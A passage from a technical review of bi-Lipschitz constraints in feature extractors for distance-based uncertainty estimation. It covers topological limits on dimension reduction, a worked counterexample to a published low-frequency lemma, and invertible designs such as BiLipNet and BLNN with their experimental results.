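| Batch normalization | Lower; the upper bound has no preset limit | Cap the largest γ/√Var and include it in the branch's product; keep it off the main path |
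| Learned projection on the shortcut | Lower, unless its smallest scaling factor exceeds α | Fill added channels with zeros; average pooling is a partial repair when the image shrinks |
| ReLU after the addition | Lower | Move it into the branch; leaky ReLU is a partial repair |
| Layer normalization | Lower; the upper bound depends on the stabilizing constant | Keep it in the branch, omit the division and include its factor in the product |
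| Dropout | Both, if it stays on with random choices | Switch it off for predictions |
| Dot-product attention | Both | Use squared-distance scores with shared query and key weights, and scale the output below 1 |

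## Downsampling and the distances that survive it

Capping or replacing individual components cannot make a typical image classifier bi-Lipschitz, because its feature vector has fewer entries than the image. The 28-layer Wide ResNet, for example, maps 3,072 numbers to 640. Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz on the whole space. This follows from standard topology, and they don't claim it as new mathematics, but they point out that earlier work on these uncertainty methods had overlooked it. They propose that a network can still preserve distances between low-resolution versions of the images.

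### Why no map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f is a bi-Lipschitz map from n-dimensional space to m-dimensional space, with m less than n. The upper bound makes f continuous, and the lower bound ensures that distinct inputs have distinct outputs. Appending n − m zeros to every output gives a map from n-dimensional space to itself that keeps both properties. Brouwer proved in 1911 that such a map sends open sets to open sets, so every output must have a small n-dimensional ball around it made up entirely of outputs. But every output ends in n − m zeros, and no n-dimensional ball consists only of such points.

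Any continuous map from a plane to a line gives the same value to some pair of opposite points on every circle, however large. The difference between the map's values at a point and at the opposite point reverses sign when the point moves halfway round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1, it implies that every continuous extractor with 640 outputs gives some image and its photographic negative identical features. At least one value in that image is 0 or 1, so the two images are at least 1 apart. Brouwer's theorem also applies to arbitrarily small regions, so every neighbourhood of every image contains two inputs that the extractor merges. We can't tell from either theorem whether the merged inputs look like photographs.

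In the Wide ResNet, the number of values falls below 3,072 only at the end. The first residual block raises it to 163,840 (160 channels of 32 by 32). The two downsampling steps reduce it to 81,920 and then 40,960, and a final average over the 8 by 8 positions of each channel leaves 640. The theorem therefore rules out a bi-Lipschitz map from the image to the 640 features, but not to the last 8 by 8 feature map. A network can halve the height and width without losing information if it adds enough channels, as i-RevNet does by moving the four pixels of each 2 by 2 patch into four separate channels.

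### Walking along directions that leave the features unchanged

Smith and colleagues also describe how to construct merged inputs. At any image, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, has 640 rows and 3,072 columns. Its null space, the set of directions that leave the features unchanged to first order, therefore has at least 2,432 dimensions. A step of length ε in the null space changes the features by order ε². The construction repeats such steps, recomputing the Jacobian before each one. After n steps with total length C = nε, the features have changed by about nε² = Cε. For a fixed C, this change shrinks as the steps get shorter.

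The function x² + y² shows this exactly. It equals 1 at (1, 0), and moving tangent to the circle leaves it unchanged to first order. Each tangential step of 0.01 raises the value by 0.0001, so 100 steps raise it to 1.01, while 1,000 steps of 0.001 raise it only to 1.001. Both walks end about 0.96 from their starting point.

The steps must also point in roughly the same direction. Smith and colleagues require only that no two steps point against each other, which would allow all of them to be perpendicular to one another. A hundred perpendicular steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.1, while the same steps in a single direction would cover 1. Smith and colleagues describe this argument as less precise than their topological proof, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

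### A bound that holds only for realistic inputs

The theorem concerns all possible arrays of pixel values, most of which look like static. Photographs presumably occupy a much thinner set, often called the data manifold, and a map to fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz on such a set. For example, the points (t, t²) with t between 0 and 1 form a curve in the plane, and keeping only the first coordinate preserves at least 44% of every distance between them. Whitney's embedding theorem implies that a smooth, bounded surface of dimension k fits into 2k + 1 dimensions without merging any points. If photographs varied in at most 319 independent ways, 640 features could be enough.

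Liu and colleagues (2022) define distance on the data manifold, so preserving distance in their sense does not conflict with the theorem. However, their proof does not show that the extractor preserves distances on the manifold, because it requires the extractor's input and output to have equal dimensions. They add that earlier work approximately preserved distances even after a large reduction in dimension. The best-known result of this kind, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees a linear map to 640 dimensions that preserves all distances among 60,000 given images to within about 25%. But the lemma covers only a finite list of images, and the map is chosen to preserve distances rather than to classify.

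*Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* points out that SNGP used none of these methods. The paper compares two replacements for the shortcut where the dimension falls. One is a spectrally normalized dense layer, and the other is a singular value decomposition, which can keep the directions in which the data vary most. Both still merge inputs that differ only in the discarded directions.

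A bound that holds only on the manifold may not cover out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because they may lie off it. In the curve example, the point (0.5, 5) is far from all the data, but keeping only the first coordinate maps it to the same number as the familiar point (0.5, 0.25). Liu and colleagues take the manifold to include unfamiliar data, such as every sentence that is not about the weather. This helps if the unfamiliar input is another natural photograph, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives SVHN images, but it helps less if the input comes from a broken camera. In either case, the training data cover only the familiar part of the manifold.

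Like semantic distance, the distance on the manifold has to be chosen, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this can be difficult for high-dimensional data. In *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2021 paper, Smith (2022) considers it impossible to describe the manifold mathematically. Smith suggests sampling it instead, perhaps with unlabelled data, and training the network not to merge the samples.

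### What a network loses when it drops pixels

A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps every second pixel in each direction. Average pooling can be split the same way. The thesis shows that one can move every decimation in a residual block to the end of the block. This works because decimation commutes with operations on single pixels, such as ReLU, and can be swapped with a convolution if one spreads out the kernel to match. A downsampling block is therefore equivalent to an ordinary block followed by decimation, which has no learned weights.

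Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies for fine texture. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is called the Nyquist limit. A wave at this limit alternates at every pixel, so it repeats every 2 pixels. After decimation, the finest wave the remaining grid can represent repeats every 4 of the original pixels, so finer waves are lost.

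After decimation, waves above the limit become identical to coarser patterns, an effect called aliasing. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1, as does a constant row of ones. Likewise, a wave that repeats every 2⅔ pixels becomes identical to one that repeats every 8. Engineers usually prevent aliasing with a low-pass filter, which removes the fine waves before decimation. Smith and colleagues use BlurPool, a blur that does this approximately.

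The filter merges just as many signals as decimation alone, but which signals merge becomes predictable. With an ideal filter, two signals become identical only if their difference lies entirely at frequencies above the limit, and the distance between any two signals with no frequencies above the limit is preserved up to a constant factor.

The Wide ResNet downsamples by 2 twice, so its last feature map has the resolution of an 8 by 8 thumbnail of a CIFAR-10 image. The thumbnail has 192 numbers across its three colours. Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard produces the largest possible pixel distance but does not change the thumbnail. Random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so the thumbnail keeps only a sixteenth of the energy, or a quarter of the distance. The convolutions before each decimation can change the strength of each wave, but only the nonlinear activations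 can turn a fine wave into a coarse one.

### A lower bound for low frequencies

The second theorem from Smith and colleagues says that a residual block preserves distances between low-pass versions of its inputs. Write H for a filter that removes everything above the limit set by the network's downsampling. For a block F(x) = x + g(x), their proof arrives at

‖H(F(x)) − H(F(y))‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖H(x) − H(y)‖.

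This is the usual lower bound for a contractive branch with a filter applied on both sides. If it held for every block, later decimation would do no harm, because decimation leaves low frequencies intact. The theorem has three conditions:

- The branch g consists of convolutions, batch normalization and ReLUs, and its Lipschitz constant α is below 1.
- The shortcut passes low frequencies on unchanged.
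- At the input to each ReLU, the difference between the two signals is "low-frequency dominant". This means that the strengths of its waves add up to at least as much in the low band as in any other band of the same width.

The proof follows the low-frequency difference through the branch. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so one that shrinks all distances also shrinks low-frequency distances. Batch normalization only rescales and shifts each channel.

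A ReLU mixes frequencies because it multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which spreads the strength of each wave over other frequencies. Smith and colleagues argue that this spreading can only flatten a distribution, so the band with the most strength cannot gain a larger share of the total. Since a ReLU also never increases the overall distance, they conclude that it cannot increase the distance within the low band. The bound then follows from the reverse triangle inequality.

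### An error in the ReLU lemma

Waves have signs, or more generally phases, so they can cancel as well as add. If they cancel outside the low band, the low band's share can grow. This possibility is missing from the smearing argument, in which wave strengths are positive amounts that can only add up.

A row of four pixels is enough to show this. Let x = (4, 2, −1, 2) and y = (0, 0, 0, 0), and let the low band contain only the mean. The Fourier transform of the difference has strengths 7, 5, 1 and 5, the first being the mean's, so the difference is low-frequency dominant. The ReLU turns x into (4, 2, 0, 2), whose strengths are 8, 4, 0 and 4. Contrary to the lemma, the mean has risen, from 1.75 to 2. Ignoring the signs, as the proof does, gives strengths of 8, 7, 5 and 7 after the ReLU, so the low band's share appears to fall from 39% to 30% when it actually rises to 50%.

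The theorem fails on the same example. With the branch g(x) = −(7/8) · ReLU(x), which has α = 7/8 and consists of a ReLU and a 1×1 convolution, the block maps x to (0.5, 0.25, −1, 0.25), whose mean is zero, and leaves y at zero. The low-frequency difference is therefore zero, although all the conditions hold. The ordinary lower bound for contractive branches still holds, since the full distance falls from 5 to about 1.2 and the bound requires only 0.625. But the remaining difference is entirely above the cutoff, so downsampling removes it. The 2022 thesis revises the proof but keeps the faulty step.

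A weaker result is easy to prove without the lemma. Let s be the length of the low-frequency part of the difference between x and y, divided by the length of the whole difference. The branch can change the output by at most α‖x − y‖, and in the worst case the whole change is in the low band. Therefore

‖H(F(x)) − H(F(y))‖ ≥ (1 − α/s) ‖H(x) − H(y)‖.

The bound is positive whenever s is greater than α. In the example, s = 0.7 and α = 0.875, so it guarantees nothing. If α were 0.5, the block would preserve at least 29% of the difference in means. Low-frequency content must now account for a large part of the difference, which is often a stronger requirement than dominance. A smaller α makes this requirement easier to meet.

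### From one block to a whole network

Even a correct theorem about one block would extend to the whole network only if its condition held again at every later block. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that it does, and they doubt that a proof is possible without further assumptions or a different architecture. A ReLU can create fine detail from a smooth input, so two images may differ mainly in low frequencies while their feature maps differ mainly in high ones.

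The constants also multiply across blocks, so this bound would shrink with depth as quickly as the ordinary one.

The Wide ResNet's last step averages each of its 640 channels over all 64 positions of the last feature map. The uncertainty methods measure distances between these averages, but Smith and colleagues set the cutoff by the resolution of the map before averaging. If we lower the cutoff to match, H reduces a CIFAR-10 image to its average colour, which is three numbers. Two photographs with the same average colour would then have a low-frequency distance of zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about them. The network evidently encodes much more than average colour in its 640 channels, since it classifies well, but the frequency argument does not show that it must.

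### Tests on trained networks

Smith and colleagues tested both the dominance condition and the theorem's conclusion on trained Wide ResNets. They trained a small 10-layer network on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) with 25 random seeds per setting, and the 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five. The spectral normalization coefficients ranged from 0.9 to 9, and some networks didn't use spectral normalization.

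They also changed the architecture to fit the theory. They moved batch normalization from the branches to the path between blocks, replaced the learned projection on the shortcut with BlurPool, and filled the added channels with zeros. The networks used in SNGP, DUE and DDU differ from this modified architecture.

On FashionMNIST, dominance held for 86% of the inputs but only 18% to 54% of the feature maps, depending on the block and the coefficient. On CIFAR-10, it held for 66% of the inputs and 17% to 95% of the feature maps. The paper describes this as a check on single images, whereas the theorem's condition concerns the difference between two images. The thesis also plots spectra of the differences between random CIFAR-10 images and between their feature maps. Most of the strength in these spectra is in the low frequencies, even where strict dominance fails.

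Smith and colleagues tested the conclusion by counting how often the branch reduced the low-frequency distance between two images. The table gives the lowest average fraction in any block.

| Coefficient c | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No normalization | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

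The low values on MNIST all come from the first block. They also vary a lot between seeds, with a reported standard error of up to 0.31. A fraction measured over 25 runs can't have a standard error that large, so the figure is probably a standard deviation.

The perfect scores in the first row may be automatic. The theorem requires comparing the branch's *outputs* after filtering, H(g(x)) and H(g(y)), but the paper's formula for the test filters the *inputs* and compares g(H(x)) with g(H(y)). Every contractive branch passes that test by definition. Even the four-pixel counterexample, whose block erases the difference in means, passes because the branch reduces the distance between the filtered inputs from 3.5 to about 3.1. The paper also gives the formula that filters the outputs when it introduces the test, so the code may have computed the right quantity. If it didn't, the first row shows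 only that the branches were contractive.

In the last row, which covers networks with no normalization, the branches reduced low-frequency distances for every pair tested on CIFAR-10 and in at least 86% of cases in every block on FashionMNIST. The cap on the spectral norm therefore can't be the cause of this behaviour in those networks. Smith and colleagues found that networks with coefficients above 1 often violated the condition early in training and mostly satisfied it by the end, but they have no theoretical explanation for this.

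The thesis concludes that the Lipschitz constant may matter less in practice than in the proof, and that a better explanation might start from another feature of the architecture. Residual connections are one candidate. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse in experiments with ResNet-18, and it attributes most of the reduction to the residual connections.

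Normalization did not appear to improve OOD detection either. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.869 at c = 0.9, 0.897 at c = 3 and 0.902 without normalization. With SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the scores were 0.935, 0.941 and 0.956, but they varied more between seeds. Smith and colleagues reported these results to show that their training setup was reasonable, not to compare coefficients, and the modified architecture may have affected the scores.

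The paper describes checks only on pairs of images from the same dataset, so the counts do not include pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

### Searching for images that collapse

Merged pairs must exist, so Smith and colleagues also wrote an algorithm to look for them. Following the Jacobian's null space exactly would require a singular value decomposition at every step, which is too slow for a large network. They track a single number instead, the distance between the current features and those of the original image:

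1. Store the features of the starting image and change the image slightly, because the gradient used below is undefined when the distance is zero.
2. Draw a random direction in pixel space.
3. Compute the gradient of the feature distance with respect to the pixels, and subtract from the random direction its component along that gradient.
4. Take a small step in the direction that remains, then return to step 2.

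Each step leaves the feature distance unchanged to first order, but small errors accumulate and the features drift. One can also choose what kind of change to look for by restricting the random directions to low or high frequencies.

On CIFAR-10 the search moved images by a distance of about 4.47. The features moved by 0.67 on average without normalization and by 0.89 with normalization at c = 0.9. The increase fits the idea that normalization makes features more sensitive, but the evidence is weak because normalization may also change the overall scale of the features. Doubling all of a network's features would double this distance without separating images any better. For the same reason, 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical feature distance between two unrelated photographs.

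Comparing frequencies within the same networks avoids the problem of scale. Low-frequency changes moved the features less than high-frequency ones did, by 0.63 against 0.90 at c = 0.9 and by 0.48 against 0.69 without normalization. The reverse would be expected if the networks mainly preserved low-frequency differences. Smith and colleagues infer that the search found smooth changes to the image that turned into fine detail inside the network, where the theorem's condition no longer holds.

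To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues put a low-pass filter after every residual block so that fine detail could not build up. The search then found no low-frequency change that left the features nearly in place, though it still found high-frequency and unrestricted changes that did. The corrected bound explains why this works when the branches are contractive. After a filter, the difference between two feature maps consists entirely of low frequencies, so s is 1 and each block preserves at least 1 − α of it. This argument does not need the faulty ReLU lemma. But the filters reduced classification accuracy so much that Smith and colleagues do not recommend them, and they leave a less restrictive version to future work.

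A random walk is also an inefficient search. In 3,072 dimensions, independent random steps are nearly perpendicular, so the distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A failed search is therefore limited evidence that no collapsing pair exists nearby. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, use a similar projection but aim every step at a chosen target image. They also add a small correction to restore any lost confidence.

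Their method altered a photograph of a goose until it looked like a Scottish terrier, while an ordinary ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it showed a goose. The method also worked for all pairs among five images from different ImageNet classes, and on a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. The network stayed confident along the straight line between each starting image and the result.

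However, this search holds constant only the confidence in one class. Many different feature vectors can give the same confidence, so a distance-based method might still distinguish the terrier's features from those of a goose. Showing feature collapse would require running the directed search on the features themselves.

### How later work cites the theorem

The DDU paper cites Smith and colleagues for the opposite of their first theorem. In it, Mukhoti and colleagues define the bi-Lipschitz constraint for all pairs of inputs and write that the analysis by Smith and colleagues "supports that spectral normalisation leads to bi-Lipschitzness". DDU's Wide ResNet reduces the dimension, so spectral normalization cannot make it bi-Lipschitz in that sense. Smith and colleagues argue only for a lower bound on low-frequency distances, under conditions that DDU's coefficient of 3 does not ensure.

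Liu and colleagues cite the same work more accurately in 2022, for the impossibility of strict preservation and for the low-frequency result, though they repeat the description of its assumptions as mild. The thesis advises caution about any claim that a model "preserves distances", and argues that preventing feature collapse entirely is not a useful design goal for a network that reduces the dimension. It also concedes that low frequencies were chosen after the fact because they suit the mathematics of convolutions. The intended guarantee therefore takes no account of which differences matter in a particular dataset. For a classifier of fabrics or tissue samples, the fine texture above the cutoff may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a familiar one.

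## Networks that are bi-Lipschitz by construction

A network can avoid the losses from downsampling by using only steps that preserve all the information in the input, provided its output has at least as many entries as the input.

### Reversible networks

i-RevNet, which moves pixels into extra channels instead of discarding them, turns a 32 by 32 image in three colours into a 16 by 16 array with 12 channels. All 3,072 numbers survive in a new order, so this step preserves every distance exactly.

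The learned part consists of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

y1 = x1 + t(x2), y2 = x2,

where t can be any neural network. The output still contains x2, so one can compute t(x2) again and subtract it to recover x1. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves. Unlike an invertible residual network, this design needs no cap on the Lipschitz constant of t, and running it backwards takes no iteration.

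*Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (Botteghi, Glas and Brune, 2026) uses a more flexible version that also multiplies x1 by exp(s(x2)), where s is a second learned network.

### Exploding inverses

An invertible layer maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs, but those outputs can be very close together. Suppose each half of the input is a single number and t(x2) = 10·x2. The inputs (0, 0) and (−10, 1) are about 10 apart, and the layer maps them to (0, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1 apart. If the next layer adds ten times the first number to the second, the two layers together shrink one direction by a factor of about 102. Four such pairs of layers shrink it by a factor of about 100 million. Each layer has an inverse in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic rounding can erase the difference between two inputs.

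Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it "exploding inverses". *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) reports that Behrmann's group observed it in commonly used invertible networks, which can become impossible to invert numerically. The Lipschitz constant of the inverse is 1/L1, so it grows without bound as the lower bound L1 approaches zero. The problem therefore also harms distance-based methods, even though they never invert the network.

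A coupling layer that only adds t(x2) is bi-Lipschitz whenever t has a finite Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 10, L1 is about 0.099 and L2 is about 10.1. The version with rescaling generally has neither bound, because the effect of x2 on the output grows with the size of x1. Botteghi and colleagues note that numerical errors get worse with depth. Spectral normalization, limits on the scaling factor and careful initialization can control these errors locally, but stability over the whole input space is often hard to guarantee.

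Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried a reversible extractor with DUQ's distance-based output layer instead of the gradient penalty. It worked well on the two moons dataset. On higher-dimensional data they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates, and they describe the memory use of reversible networks without pooling as unreasonably high. They conclude that reducing the dimension is important to their models' success. They give no numbers for the failed attempts, so we can't tell whether the networks trained badly or trained well but still produced poor features.

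### Leaky ReLU and controlled singular values

An ordinary network without shortcuts can also satisfy both bounds. Leaky ReLU, with slope 1 for positive inputs and a positive slope a < 1 for negative inputs, multiplies the difference between two numbers by a factor between a and 1. If the weight matrix before it has smallest singular value s and largest S, the layer multiplies distances by at least a·s and at most S.

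Unlike spectral normalization, orthogonal matrices control s, because their singular values all equal 1. Luo and colleagues review several ways to produce such matrices from unconstrained parameters.

With orthogonal weights, L2 is 1 and L1 depends only on the activation. At the common slope of 0.01, L1 becomes too small to be useful within a few layers. Keeping L1 at 0.01 or more over ten layers requires a slope of at least 0.63, which makes the activation close to linear, so a deep network of this kind can keep a useful lower bound only by giving up most of its nonlinearity.

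### BiLipNet: a branch that cannot pull backwards

Wang and colleagues restrict the direction of the branch's contribution, which allows a much larger branch. Each block of their BiLipNet computes F(x) = μx + H(x), where μ is the lower bound the designer wants. The branch H must be monotone, meaning that the change in its output never has a component opposite to the change in its input, so it cannot cancel any of μx. If H also has a Lipschitz constant of at most ν − μ, the block multiplies distances by at least μ and at most ν.

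With one hidden layer, the simplest such branch is

H(x) = Uᵀσ(Ux + b),

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The same matrix U carries the signal into the hidden layer and, transposed, back out. For a small change v in the input, the dot product of v with the change in H is a sum of squares weighted by the slopes of σ, so it can't be negative. The Lipschitz constant of H is at most the square of U's spectral norm, so that norm must not exceed √(ν − μ).

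In one dimension, μ = 0.1 and ν = 10 allow the block 0.1x + 9.9·ReLU(x). Its slope is 0.1 left of zero and 10 right of zero, so it attains both bounds. A block with a contractive branch can't have a slope above 2.

When a block has several hidden layers, Wang and colleagues connect each layer directly to the block's input and output and derive a single matrix inequality that covers all the weights, which avoids multiplying the layers' separate norms. They keep the inequality satisfied throughout training by computing the weights from free parameters with the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix into one with perpendicular columns of length 1. Gradient descent can change the free parameters in any way without breaking the bounds, and every set of weights that satisfies the inequality corresponds to some choice of free parameters.

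The network alternates these blocks with orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect the features without changing distances. L1 is then the product of the blocks' μ values, and L2 is the product of their ν values. To get L1 = 0.1 and L2 = 10 from two blocks, the designer can set μ = 0.316 and ν = 3.16 in each.

The forward pass is an explicit formula, and only the inverse needs an iterative solver. At the same width and depth, the network has about 1.5 times as many parameters as one with spectral normalization. Convolutions need even more memory because their Cayley transform involves Fourier transforms. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the standard SNGP network already filled about 95% of the graphics card's memory, so they had to make it narrower to compare the two designs at equal size.

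### BLNN: the gradient of a convex function

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set both bounds for a whole network with two numbers, α and β. Their bi-Lipschitz neural network (BLNN) computes its output in these steps:

1. Take a network G that is convex in its input y. Nonnegative weights between the hidden layers and convex, nondecreasing activations ensure this.
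2. Add a quadratic term to get F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β). The gradient of F now stretches every distance by at least 1/β.
3. For a given input x, find the y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y), where ⟨y, x⟩ is the dot product. Call it y*.
4. Output y* + αx.

At the maximizer y*, the gradient of F equals x, so the map from x to y* is the inverse of the gradient of F. That gradient stretches distances by at least 1/β, so its inverse stretches them by at most β. The map is also monotone, so adding αx gives a lower bound of α. Therefore L1 = α and L2 = α + β, however many layers G has.

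Two simple cases show the range. If G is zero, y* is βx and the output is (α + β)x. If G(y) is a very steep parabola, y* stays near zero and the output is close to αx.

Step 3 requires solving an optimization problem for every input. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi use gradient descent, and save time in training by starting from the solution they found for the same example in the previous epoch. They also derive a formula for the training gradient that needs only the final y*, not the intermediate steps. With this formula, a BLNN needs roughly ten times the computation and memory of an ordinary network on inputs the size of CIFAR images. Without it, computation rises by about another factor of 10 and memory by about another factor of 100.

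Gradient descent stops before it reaches the exact maximum, so the bounds hold only approximately. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the upper bound converges to the right value as the number of steps grows. They could not prove the same for the lower bound at a finite number of steps, although it behaved similarly in their experiments.

A single BLNN also can't compute every bi-Lipschitz map. Its output is always the gradient of a convex function, so it can't represent, for example, a rotation of the plane by 30 degrees. Stacking several BLNNs removes this restriction, but then the bounds multiply again.

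### How close trained networks come to their upper bound

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi compared the designs on a function with a jump, which equals x below zero and x + 1 above it. The best fit under a Lipschitz limit of L has a slope of about L at the jump. They trained each network on 300 points and measured the steepest slope it reached, as a percentage of L:

| Design | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
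| Spectral normalization | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| BiLipNet | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |
| BLNN | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The BLNN is clearly the tightest here. The figures for BiLipNet seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who fitted a step function with limits of 0.1 and 10 and found BiLipNet much closer to the best possible fit than networks with spectral normalization. But a loose bound can't explain the last column. BiLipNet reached a slope of 5.9 when the limit was 10 and only 3.4 when it was 50. The higher limit allows every network that the lower one does, so the difference must come from training. A ramp with slope 50 is only about 0.02 wide and contains one or two of the 300 training points, so the data do little to steer a network towards it. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also left out BiLipNet's orthogonal layers.

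Both comparisons use functions of one variable, and the table covers only the upper bound, so neither comparison shows how close a network for images comes to its lower bound.

### What the uncertainty experiments found

Wang and colleagues used BiLipNet as the feature extractor for SNGP's Gaussian process and compared it with an SNGP network that had the same bounds. On the two moons dataset, with L1 = 0.73 and L2 = 1.33, BiLipNet completely separated a cluster of OOD points from the training data, but SNGP did not. SNGP needed much looser bounds, 0.001 and 6.9, for a similar result. A tighter parameterization can therefore separate OOD points better under the same bounds, at least in two dimensions.

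For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they removed batch normalization from SNGP and set its branch constant c below 1, so that its bounds held. Each network had three components, and each component had L1 = (1 − c)⁴ and L2 = (1 + c)⁴. These bounds cover the components separately, not the path from image to features. On CIFAR-10 with c = 0.35, BiLipNet classified 84.5% of test images correctly and SNGP 62.7%. The CIFAR-100 accuracies below include SNGP with batch normalization, which has no certified bounds:

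| c | SNGP, no batch normalization | BiLipNet | SNGP, batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9% | 51.0% | 72.3% |
| 0.65 | 33.0% | 55.2% | 67.8% |
| 0.35 | 26.5% | 54.4% | 61.9% |

BiLipNet performs much better than the other certified design, but its best result is 17 points below that of the best uncertified network. The guarantee doesn't account for the whole gap, because batch normalization also makes networks easier to train. On corrupted images, BiLipNet outperformed the uncertified network at c = 0.35, with 41.1% against 37.0%.

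BiLipNet was better calibrated than certified SNGP on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 1 to 2 percentage points for BiLipNet and about 6 to 7 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100 it was 19 to 23 points for BiLipNet and 10 to 13 for SNGP, a difference Wang and colleagues call slight. They report no AUROC for OOD images, so these experiments don't show whether BiLipNet detects unfamiliar photographs better.

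Kinoshita and Toyoizumi did measure OOD detection. They replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with a BLNN feature extractor. On two moons, α = 2 and β = 4 gave 99.5% accuracy and a tighter region of confidence around the data than the original DUQ. The classifier did no better than random guessing with α = 5, or with α = 2 and β = 5 (51.8%). Those last settings permit every function that α = 2 and β = 4 permit, so training was unreliable near the good settings.

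With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, the BLNN raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 against MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 against NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. These networks used α = 0, which sets no positive lower bound, so a guaranteed L1 can't explain the gains. In a run on shrunken images with a positive α of 0.2, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.960 against NotMNIST but only from 0.870 to 0.876 against MNIST.

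The baseline was also weak. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported 0.955 for DUQ on FashionMNIST against MNIST, using a small convolutional network.

DUQ's output layer weakens the guarantee further. It multiplies the features by a learned matrix for each class before measuring the distance to that class's centroid. This matrix can remove differences that the extractor preserved, so even a large α doesn't guarantee that different inputs will have different distances to the centroids.

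To distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi placed a convolutional BLNN in front of an ordinary DUQ network. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but the ordinary network could still map any two of its inputs to the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had reached 0.927 with DUQ alone. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet in DUQ but found no settings that made it competitive.

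### Why image classifiers seldom use these designs

The number of features is the main obstacle. A strict lower bound requires at least as many features as input values, or 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. DDU fits a Gaussian density to each class, and with that many features each covariance matrix would have about 11 billion distinct entries.

Both direct parameterizations keep the dimension fixed. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi describe reducing it by placing a matrix that drops coordinates between two BLNNs, but this preserves only the upper bound. Botteghi and colleagues similarly set all but a few outputs of an invertible network to zero, then run the network backwards to reconstruct the input. This improved on ordinary autoencoders for compressing fluid simulations, where the aim is to reproduce familiar kinds of data, but like any reduction in dimension, it still maps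 some different inputs to the same point.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also offer a partial BLNN, which enforces the bounds for only some of the input variables and needs much less computation. With it they reached 100% training accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100, but that dataset had been designed around one special variable, so the result doesn't show that the method scales to bounds on a whole image.

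A designer would also have to give up pooling and, in most cases, pretrained weights, since an ordinary network's weights don't satisfy the constraints. Even then, the guarantee would cover only distances between pixel values.

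## Two-sided gradient penalties

A gradient penalty is a term in the training loss, so a designer can add one without changing the architecture. The network can keep its pooling layers and have fewer features than input values. However, the penalty does not guarantee any bound on the distance between two inputs' features. Among DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU, only DUQ uses a gradient penalty.

### DUQ's penalty and its one-sided version

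DUQ gives each class c a score K_c between 0 and 1 by applying the radial basis function to the distance from the class centroid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) add this term to the loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, so its norm measures how fast the sum of the class scores can change when the pixels change. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against classification. The one-sided version acts only when the norm is above 1:

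λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)

| Gradient norm | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56λ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9λ | 3λ |

Only the two-sided penalty discourages scores that don't change with the input. But the penalty for a completely flat score is at most λ, while the penalty for a steep one has no upper limit.

Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". They pushed the gradient towards zero to help networks generalize, and Ross and Doshi-Velez did the same in 2018 to make networks more robust and easier to interpret. Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the two-sided form for GANs. A one-sided penalty would have met their requirements, but they found the two-sided one worked better in practice. Later work on GANs favoured the one-sided form on both theoretical and practical grounds. DUQ, unlike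 a GAN, needs the penalty on small gradients to discourage feature collapse.

### The second backward pass

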